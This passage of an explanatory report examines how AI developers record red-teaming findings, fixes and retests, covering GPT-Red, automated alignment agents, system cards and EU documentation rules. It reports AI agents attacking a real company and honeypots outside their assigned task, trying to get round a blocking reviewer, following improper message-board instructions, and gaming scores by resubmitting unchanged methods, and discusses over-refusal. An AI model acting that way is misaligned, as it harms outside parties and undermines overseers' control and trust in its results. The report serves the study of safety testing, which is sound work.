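It is also hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. Earlier versions of it had already helped to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with those models understates what attacker models contributed, while comparing it with GPT-5.1 includes every other change OpenAI made in the meantime. The best evidence about cause is an experiment in which the team trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the same model with the ability to test drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports the method,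 but measuring GPT-Red's share of GPT-5.6's improvement would require retraining GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks, the same problem that Team B had with its refund chatbot.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of known injections in connected services such as email, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them, so most of that gain came before GPT-Red was finished. Resistance to stronger attacks on web search and function calls rose more steadily, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra, which is cheaper and less capable than Sol, reached 94.6%, so resistance doesn't simply increase with capability.

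Jailbreaks provide a rough comparison because GPT-Red has had less training on them. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. If an unrelated change had made GPT-5.6 harder to attack in general, its jailbreak score would probably have risen too. That makes GPT-Red a more likely cause of the gains against prompt injection, though OpenAI calls its jailbreak results directional and is still changing the test.

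OpenAI's evidence on over-refusal is thinner. The company acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more, and says it designed tests for this and found normal capabilities unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives a score. The claim is plausible because the training rewarded defenders for finishing their tasks, but readers can't check it. Users may still notice more refusals from Sol, because OpenAI launched it with new cybersecurity filters that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. The company expects the filters to interfere with some harmless requests and lets people retry on a less capable model. If Sol seems more reluctant, the filters are a more likely cause than the training.

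All of these results come from OpenAI's own testing. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-5.6, but the system card lists their work under jailbreaks, safeguards, alignment, monitoring and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so their work isn't an independent check on the prompt-injection scores.

### What outsiders cannot repeat

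OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers can't use the harmful skills it was trained to have. This is a good reason, since GPT-Red beat nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5, and people may still be using those models. Outsiders can argue about whether the scenarios were realistic, but they can't repeat the first four tests in the table without access to GPT-Red.

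Outsiders also can't use GPT-Red on other companies' chatbots. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.05% is exceptional or whether several current models would do as well against an attacker that had never trained on them. OpenAI could run GPT-Red against a model with public weights and publish the score, so that other researchers could attack the same model with their own tools and compare the results.

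The measure will also change over time, because OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers for each generation. If the next model fails more often against the next attacker, the attacker may have improved. To separate the attacker's effect from the model's, OpenAI would have to run old and new attackers against old and new models. Wallace and colleagues did this on a small scale with saved versions from one training run, and found that later attackers were better against nearly all the defenders, early and late. In the system card, OpenAI takes the scores for older models from their latest versions, and warns that they may differ from the values it published at launch. A reader who compares tables from several system cards may therefore see differences that come from changes in the model versions or the test.

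Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks with the responses of an older model and of GPT-5.6, so outsiders can see what resisting an attack looks like. But like any published attacks, these eight are a poor test of newer models. Outside researchers can also build their own attackers with the code that Liu and colleagues released, but they can't easily match the scale of a commercial model's training run.

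### Models that look for the fix

GPT-Red automates the search for failures, and in August 2026 researchers at Anthropic automated the search for fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection. That March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had presented an agent that did similar work on sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

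For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to another model, which checked for rule-breaking. They then trained a small open-weight model, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores and code. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any test data.

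Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (score after − score before) / (1 − score before), so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieves 90% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. This stopped the agents from doing well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

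For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them helped in simulated conversations run with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over, which fits Angulo and colleagues' warning about models that learn the pattern of a test.

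The comparison group was 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours and their best method beat the best human idea. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest and conclude only that agents can try out promising methods at a scale people can't match.

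They also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that they could have managed without that research.

A monitor confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted a method unchanged because random variation might raise its score. One resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted. A developer who reruns a safety test until it passes is making the same mistake, and only a record of the failed runs would reveal it.

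The team also tried the method on a model closer to a commercial chatbot, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on it for about 60 hours. It could write training data but not invent new training methods, and the team rejected anything that increased over-refusal or made the model better at recognising tests. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit was an independent check in the main study, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the 65% probably overstates how well the solution worked.

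The team checked the small models for side effects less thoroughly, testing only maths, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so a method that made them refuse harmless requests might have passed. The approach also needs a benchmark for each failure. In April 2025 OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so agents like these would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

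Outsiders can repeat much more of this study than of OpenAI's. Anthropic released the software that runs the agents, the benchmarks are public, and anyone can download the small models. Each method comes with its code and a description that the agent had to finish before seeing its score, so readers can trace a particular change in training to a measured effect. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Opus 4.8, because it needs an early version of the model that only Anthropic has.

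## What developers write down after red-teaming

Developers of commercial chatbots don't have to describe a change before they measure its effect, as the agents in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment did. Outsiders learn about a fix only if the developer recorded the failure and the repair, tested again, and published the result.

### Six published exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six red-teaming exercises found by searching for reports and news stories. Five each tested a single model: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. In the sixth, attendees of the hacker conference DEF CON attacked various models.

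All six exercises turned up harmful or risky behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision against releasing the model. Developers published examples of the behaviour from only three of the exercises. Anthropic released the full set of attacks Ganguli and colleagues had collected, while OpenAI and DeepMind released selected examples for GPT-4 and Gopher. Anthropic withheld its national security findings as too sensitive, and was piloting a way to share them privately with the people they affected.

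The reports included less about the fixes. Some proposed fixes were concrete, such as training an attacker model and a chatbot together, and others were only ideas. When the public could already use the model, developers often left out the specifics. There was no standard for reporting how much a fix had improved a model, so Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a company had dealt with the risks it found.

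Six cases are not a representative sample, and the companies may have kept better records in private. The search was also unlikely to find models abandoned after testing, since companies would have little reason to publish reports about them. Practice has also changed since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's most capable widely released model, describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model even from use inside the company. The choice of cases is a less likely explanation for the missing details about fixes, because companies chose to publicise these exercises.

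### Who tests, and when

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about their red-teaming work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. Participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

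In security work, a red team traditionally attacks and a separate blue team defends. In several of these organisations, the same people did both. One participant described designing tests, simulating attacks, writing up the results and sending suggested fixes to other departments. Another participant's team split an app among its members, attacked it, and then worked out where and how to fix it.

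Having the same people find and repair failures saves time, and they know how each failure happened. But testers who don't have to explain a failure to anyone else have less reason to write it down, and they may judge their own repairs. Combining the roles can also narrow the search for failures. One participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for bugs along the same lines.

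Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a finding about the basic design means expensive rework. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win. In a test of weather-prediction software, the red team paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Managers later ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the weakness. If an exercise ends like this, a report that counts the failures found will make the system look safer than it is.

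Some teams tested only for what regulators would check. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A fixed list makes it easy to repeat the test after changing the chatbot, but it covers only the harms on the list.

Automated tools would also make tests easier to repeat. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One of them, who tested a social media company's chatbot, said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red doesn't contradict this, because few organisations could use as much computing power on an attacker.

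Ren and colleagues relied on accounts from a small group of mostly young testers, some of them recruited through others' recommendations. Their counts are therefore weak evidence of how common these practices are, especially at the largest American developers. But other organisations also face pressure to ship despite testers' doubts. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 although some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off.

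### From a finding to a fix or a test

Software companies usually track each fault with a ticket, an entry in a shared system that is assigned to someone and stays open until that person resolves the fault. A ticket for a chatbot failure could link the original conversation to the fix and the retest. Microsoft and OpenAI have each published an account of their red-teaming. Neither account describes a ticket, but both show some of the steps between a finding and the company's response.

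By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team only identifies risks, and that product teams develop the fixes. The red team records each finding under standard headings that cover the system, the person whose behaviour the tester imitated, the techniques, the weakness, the resulting harm and the steps needed to reproduce the attack. The person might be a scammer or an ordinary user, since some failures need no attacker. With this information, a product team can repeat the failure without asking the tester.

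Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair in one of their five case studies. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-handling program, and a malicious file could make the service reach internal resources. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no retest, but their account of the repair is convincing because the changes directly addressed a known fault in a particular program.

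The case studies about model behaviour are less clear about what happened afterwards. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused requests for illegal content in text, but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. The paper lists the weakness as insufficient safety training but doesn't say what anyone did about it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why harmful replies are harder to handle than ordinary security flaws. The tester may not know why a prompt produced the reply or how likely it is to do so again. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful, so judging it requires a detailed policy. One way to estimate how often a prompt fails is to repeat the test. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. An engineer can close a ticket for the FFmpeg flaw once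 the new version is running, but needs failure rates from before and after the fix to close one for a biased image generator.

Microsoft also uses "break-fix cycles," which alternate red-teaming and repairs until a model withstands a wide range of attacks. It used them on its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give failure rates by round, so their account shows less about the effect of each round than Dinan and colleagues' 2019 paper does.

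After a red-teaming campaign, according to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff decide which findings an existing policy covers and whether they break it. If no policy applies, staff must decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. A finding can therefore change the company's standard as well as its chatbot, so a later test may score the same reply differently.

Some findings become automated evaluations. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to develop safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples for generating many more. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the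 language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten the forbidden ones.

This turns a few findings into a test that OpenAI can easily run on every version. But GPT-4 both wrote the additional prompts and judged the results, so the test may miss kinds of request that GPT-4 doesn't recognise as harmful. The overall score also doesn't show the result for each finding, so if the pass rate is 95%, the original tester can't tell whether their prompt is among the 5% that still get through.

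### One incident followed through the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In July, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

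After the incident, OpenAI added a second flag to some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, placing it in the surrounding test equipment, outside the assigned target. A well-behaved model should not touch this decoy, called a honeypot, however often it fails at the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI ran both models without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its public products.

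| Failure tested by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a honeypot outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer that blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Readers know what happened in July and how the two models did on a test that the incident inspired, but they know much less about what OpenAI changed in between. OpenAI writes that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks, and that it didn't build training environments to imitate this test or the incident. This makes the result stronger evidence of a general improvement, because Astra had not practised on honeypots. But it also means that there is no single change to credit for the fall from 55.4% to zero, since Astra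 differs from Sol in its pre-training data, its reinforcement learning and much else. Team B's result with the refund chatbot has the same weakness.

On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the test relates to the training and the incident, and it warns that the zero result covers only two planted services in unusually hard problems. The message-board test also draws on the July incident, in which the agents communicated with one another. OpenAI revised that test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so Sol's 52% does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

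Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI isolates the effect of a written policy on when to ask the user for approval by testing the models in simulated workplaces with and without it. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or disclosure of private data, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of disclosing data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Only the instructions differed within each comparison, so this is the same kind of evidence as Team A's. Astra's caution seems to come mostly from its weights, which fits OpenAI's statement that it trained the model to take care with actions that have serious consequences.

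Other scores in the card need more caution, because OpenAI chose the test cases partly for being hard for older models. It generated its fixed set of jailbreaks with attacker models targeting earlier GPT models, and it says lower scores for those models are expected as a result. Dinan and colleagues' original classifier scored zero for a similar reason. OpenAI used an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training to write half the prompts, which tests whether what Astra learned generalizes but doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

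Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, produced a more independent figure for prompt injection by testing both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. If an attacker made 15 attempts per scenario, at least one would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to continued GPT-Red training, but this result can't confirm that explanation.

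In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also describes changes to its filters. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity. It also used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different requests, and then improved the filters' coverage of them. This links the jailbreak findings to a particular layer of the system, although OpenAI describes the improvement only as significant.

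OpenAI has edited the Astra card since publication and keeps a dated log of the changes. On September 9 it removed a plot comparing models, "to reduce confusion", so checking that comparison now requires an old copy. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original tests wrongly. OpenAI also posted the card's introduction separately on September 3, as *Safety overview* (2026), but that version lacks the card's sentence about the limitations of the alignment tests.

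OpenAI also dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. One covered web search and function calls, where models' resistance had been increasing up to Sol. Retiring an easy test is reasonable, but a final score for Astra would have completed the series.

### A changed rating for Claude

A company can also respond to a finding by changing its assessment of the risk. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

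Here a reader can follow an event to a published change and the reason for it. But the change is to a rating, which is a judgement and can't be remeasured the way a failure rate can. The new rating could mean that the models are more dangerous than Anthropic had thought, or that the tests were set up so badly that they showed little about the models. To trace the incidents to a fix, a reader would need to know what Anthropic changed in the models or the test set-up, and how often models left the permitted area before and after.

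Anthropic also revises its cards after publication. Two days after it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it added a list of changes. Most of them correct the document, for example by replacing the wrong model name on several figures. One concerns the product, noting that the earlier text described the initial version of Anthropic's safeguards on the development of advanced language models, which were hidden and which the company agreed to make visible after criticism. An entry like this helps outsiders date a change that they could easily have mistaken for a change in the model.

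### Reasons for keeping quiet

Publishing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its misuse, Ahmad and colleagues warn, and this is developers' best reason for withholding details. The danger can last a long time, because many weaknesses of AI models have no known complete fix (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). This justifies withholding the text of an attack that still works, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the type of failure, the date and kind of fix, or the failure rates before and after. OpenAI published the 55.4% figure for Sol without giving anyone a usable attack.

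Secrecy can also leave other companies' users exposed. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data and reported it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Developers could coordinate without telling the public how the attack worked.

Companies can reasonably keep the details of their training from competitors, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that a company can explain a failure without revealing those details. Worries about reputation are harder for any one company to overcome. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because the least compliant would attract regulators and the safest would sacrifice customers' experience. Such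 a company won't volunteer a list of its failures while its competitors publish nothing.

Legal risk is harder to assess. A developer might fear that a written record of a known failure will be used against it in court. That is plausible, but it's as much a reason not to keep the record as not to publish it. Evidence of a quick, successful fix could also help the developer's defence. The legal risk to outside testers is better documented. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security researchers. A tester who worries about breaking those policies may decide not to report a failure, in which case the developer has nothing to record.

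Users' complaints may include medical or family details, so privacy is a strong reason not to publish them. But a company can test its models on the complaints and publish the results. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, then checks whether a new model repeats the flagged error. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold red-team conversations, because the testers usually invent the situations. Ganguli and colleagues published theirs after filtering them.

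The last reason is the volume of data. Feffer and colleagues accept that releasing all red-teaming data could overwhelm the people it is meant to inform, and attacker models have since added to the volume. That is a reason to publish a good summary. They want developers to name the important risks that testers knowingly left unexamined, which takes a few lines, and their list of questions for future exercises includes who is responsible for each fix.

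They also found that none of the reports on the six exercises gave the full cost. The reports usually included crowdworkers' pay but not the cost of experts, although two of the exercises ran for six or seven months. A total would help outsiders judge whether they could afford similar tests. Publishing it would barely help attackers and would reveal nothing about users.

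## Proposals for recording what red-teaming changed

Companies that publish accounts of their red-teaming seldom include enough for a reader to trace a failure to its fix. A full record would cover the failure, the intervention, its measured effect and its side effects, all of which Team A could list for its refund sentence. Researchers have proposed several kinds of record since 2022, and European law now requires developers of the largest models to document some of this for regulators. Most of the proposals cover either the failure or the change thoroughly, but few connect the two.

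### Describing the failure

Someone who finds a failure in a commercial chatbot must work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that collect such reports for AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and their categories were hard to match across forms. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. A person who wants every affected company to know may therefore have to fill in a separate form for each.

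Most of the forms also collect only the model's name, sometimes with a free-text box for anything else. Developers told the team they need the version, the location and how the person reached the model. Without these details, a developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved differently on the website and through the API, so a report that mentioned only "GPT-4o" would have left OpenAI unsure which to examine.

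FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre. As Majumdar and colleagues summarise it, that paper called for standard report templates, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and coordination centres that forward reports to subscribers by tag. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

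FLARE-AI provides a form for reporting flaws. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what comes next. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to the chosen developers, agencies and databases.

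The reporter writes a flaw report before the developer has responded, so the report can't describe the fix. Conventional software security solves this problem by giving each vulnerability a public identifier that later repair notices can cite. A chatbot developer could similarly add its own entry to a flaw report after making a change.

Companies that test many models have developed their own formats. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a platform from their security company, Dreadnode, that runs attacks automatically and records the results as "findings". Each finding includes a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, the attack and the reply, the methods that produced them, and a link to the whole conversation. Tags connect it to published security and risk guidance. A person can overrule the automatic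 judge and write down why, and the platform then recalculates its totals. Readers can then see where the judge made mistakes, which a success rate alone would not show.

The company's own test of the platform shows why a record needs counts as well as percentages. Dheekonda and colleagues ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, and reported an attack success rate of 85%. They also classified the outcomes as 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, which makes the success rate 62% even if partial successes count. The 85% matches the number of findings, 573 out of 674. Of those findings, 152 were of low severity, which is exactly the difference between 573 and the 421 full and partial successes. The 85% apparently counts 152 refusals as successes, which readers can notice only because the paper gives the counts.

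The fields listed for a finding do not include the developer's response, a retest or a side effect. The platform can export successful attacks as training data. If the developer recorded which attacks it used, this would connect a finding to an intervention.

### Describing the change

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that records a system's goals and how they change. Many developers already publish model cards, short documents describing a model's uses and limits, and could issue a new one with each version. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a card doesn't explain why the designers chose a training method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

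A Reward Report has six parts, covering basic details of the system, what it optimises, the people and institutions it affects, how it works, how its designers evaluated it, and how they will maintain it. In the template, designers list the measures that feed the reward signal and those they watch but leave out of it. They also record known cases in which a system earned reward without doing what its designers wanted. If the reward combines several terms, they explain how they chose each term's weight.

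In the last part of a Reward Report, the designers set dates for revising the report and name events that would prompt an earlier revision, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. They also log each update with its date, the reason for it and what they learned. The log distinguishes a Reward Report from most other documentation because each entry refers back to what the designers believed before.

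A Reward Report for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have required OpenAI to write down how much weight users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had relative to its primary reward signal, and to consider whether to track a measure of sycophancy. A 2023 version of the Reward Reports paper already lists thumbs ratings as a possible source of reward for a language model. But the report would have recorded a side effect only if someone had chosen to measure it, so an engineer who hadn't thought of flattery could have completed every part without mentioning it.

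Gilbert and colleagues tried their format on one chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' feedback. They corresponded with its designers and drew on the model and model cards, which Meta had released to researchers. In their report, they asked how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. Their other worked examples were a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control. They committed to updating the BlenderBot report as problems emerged, but a first edition can't show how well the log of changes works.

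A public change log is simpler. Developers already publish partial ones, including xAI's and Anthropic's system prompts, OpenAI's release notes, and the lists of corrections in system cards. To make a fix traceable, each entry would need to state when the change took effect, which products and versions it affected, the reason for it, and the identifier of the finding that led to it. Entries for prompt changes could also include the exact text. Existing logs usually give the date and sometimes the text, but rarely the reason and almost never a measurement.

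Software could automatically record the date and text of each prompt a company deploys, as Willison suggested to xAI, and a person could add the reason. When a company retrains a model, the software could record the new version's name and which datasets and reward signals changed. The public version might give only the general kind of change, such as "user ratings added to the reward". That is less than a competitor would want to know, but it would have let users know which update to check for flattery.

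### Describing the effect

The 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises by Feffer and colleagues ends with a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Before the exercise, organisers state which version they will test, including any extra training, and which safeguards are in place. They also name the weakness they are looking for, how much of that risk they would accept, and what will count as success. Defining success in advance would prevent disputes like the one over whether Llama Scout failed 62% or 85% of the time.

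During the exercise, organisers record who the testers are, what might bias them, and their instructions, time, computing power, tools and access to the model. These details matter for later comparisons because different instructions alone can change the success rate.

Afterwards the organisers write down what they found, who may read it, and why they are withholding anything. They also describe the proposed fixes, how they will evaluate them, who will carry them out, and who will hold those people to account. No other proposal here has organisers name a person responsible for the repair. But these are all plans, so a team could answer every question before repairing anything. The list also has no question about side effects, although Team A's refund sentence made the chatbot worse at granting refunds that customers were owed. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking for side effects and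 call red-teaming without such follow-up "performative".

| Proposal | Failure | Intervention | Measured effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reports (Longpre and colleagues) | in detail | no | no | no |
| Structured findings (Dheekonda and colleagues) | in detail, with the conversation | no | no | no |
| Reward Reports (Gilbert and colleagues) | known and unexpected failures | yes, with the reason | evaluation at each revision | only what designers choose to measure |
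| Public change logs | rarely | full text for prompts, a summary for training | rarely | rarely |
| Exercise questions (Feffer and colleagues) | yes | the plan, and who is responsible | how the team will test it | no |

A developer could cover most of the table with a flaw report, a change log entry that cites it, and the results of a retest. To detect side effects, the developer would also have to run a separate set of tests on harmless requests before and after every change.

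### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and its Annex XI lists the contents. For models with "systemic risk", the documentation must also include evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing and of model adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the leading commercial chatbots exceed.

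Annex XI therefore puts red-teaming and retraining in the same document, but it doesn't require the developer to connect them. A company could describe its testers in one chapter and its post-training in another without telling a regulator which finding led to which change. Article 55 comes closer to requiring that connection for serious incidents, which these developers must document and report without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.

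The documentation is not public, but developers must give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, which must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of information about its abilities and limits.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they are complying. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report includes the system prompt and describes the model's versions and how their safeguards differ. The developer must revise the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out details that would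 weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

Under the Act, these duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. These include GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut down its last dated versions in January 2027 and so may never have to produce this documentation for it. The sycophantic update might not have qualified for the safety report anyway. The code's list of systemic risks focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a chatbot that praises a bad business plan does not easily fit even the last category.

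Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incident reporting for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a reason to agree on common formats. FLARE-AI doesn't yet prepare submissions for regulators, although some of the organisations it sends reports to can forward them.

### Evidence of use

Change logs are the most widely used of these records, probably because a company can keep one without anyone else's cooperation. The company can also stop updating it without telling anyone, as xAI appears to have done with its prompts.

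FLARE-AI has support from organisations that would have to receive its reports. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found. Several organisations that advised on the design, including the security centre CERT, the non-profit MITRE and Hugging Face, have committed to connecting their systems to it. The team leaves measuring whether people report more flaws, or whether developers respond to them faster, to future work.

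Feffer and colleagues also leave testing their questions with the people who would use them for later work. Reward Reports depend on volunteers to contribute reports for well-known systems, and in the BlenderBot case outsiders did work that a developer would ordinarily have to do.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even established documents like model cards and system cards are adopted unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Their survey leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

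Angulo and colleagues designed a short form for reporting test scores, with fields for the groups tested, the effort testers made to draw out a model's abilities, the checks for contamination, and whether the testers had regenerated the test items. Two outside coders then looked for this information in 41 existing documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 research papers. Only 13% of the documents reported the testers' effort, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. Red-teaming reports need the same information about effort, because attack success rates depend on the number of attempts.

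### One record, filled in

The table below applies the proposals to one case, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Three of its seven fields (attempts, retest and side effects) should contain measurements.

| Field | Entry | Can public sources fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | the update released to ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, which staff called HH; it replaced GG, from late March | yes, though the internal names come from the New York Times |
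| Finding | excessive praise and agreement, including support for impulsive decisions | yes, but the surviving examples are mostly screenshots |
| Attempts | no test for sycophancy before release; no published count afterwards | no |
| Change | system prompt edited on April 27; return to GG from April 28 | yes, but the text of the prompt comes from a leak |
| Retest | no published figures; OpenAI wrote that the prompt edit removed "much of the negative impact" | no |
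| Side effects | users lost whatever HH did better than GG; no published test of what else the new prompt changed | no |
| Uncertainty | how much each training change contributed, and whether the old prompt made the flattery worse | partly |

Public sources can fill in the descriptive fields but none of the fields that need measurements. The record is still more complete than it would be for most failures, because OpenAI wrote a long account of this one and journalists interviewed its staff. For a typical update to a commercial chatbot, an outsider could probably enter only a version name and a date.

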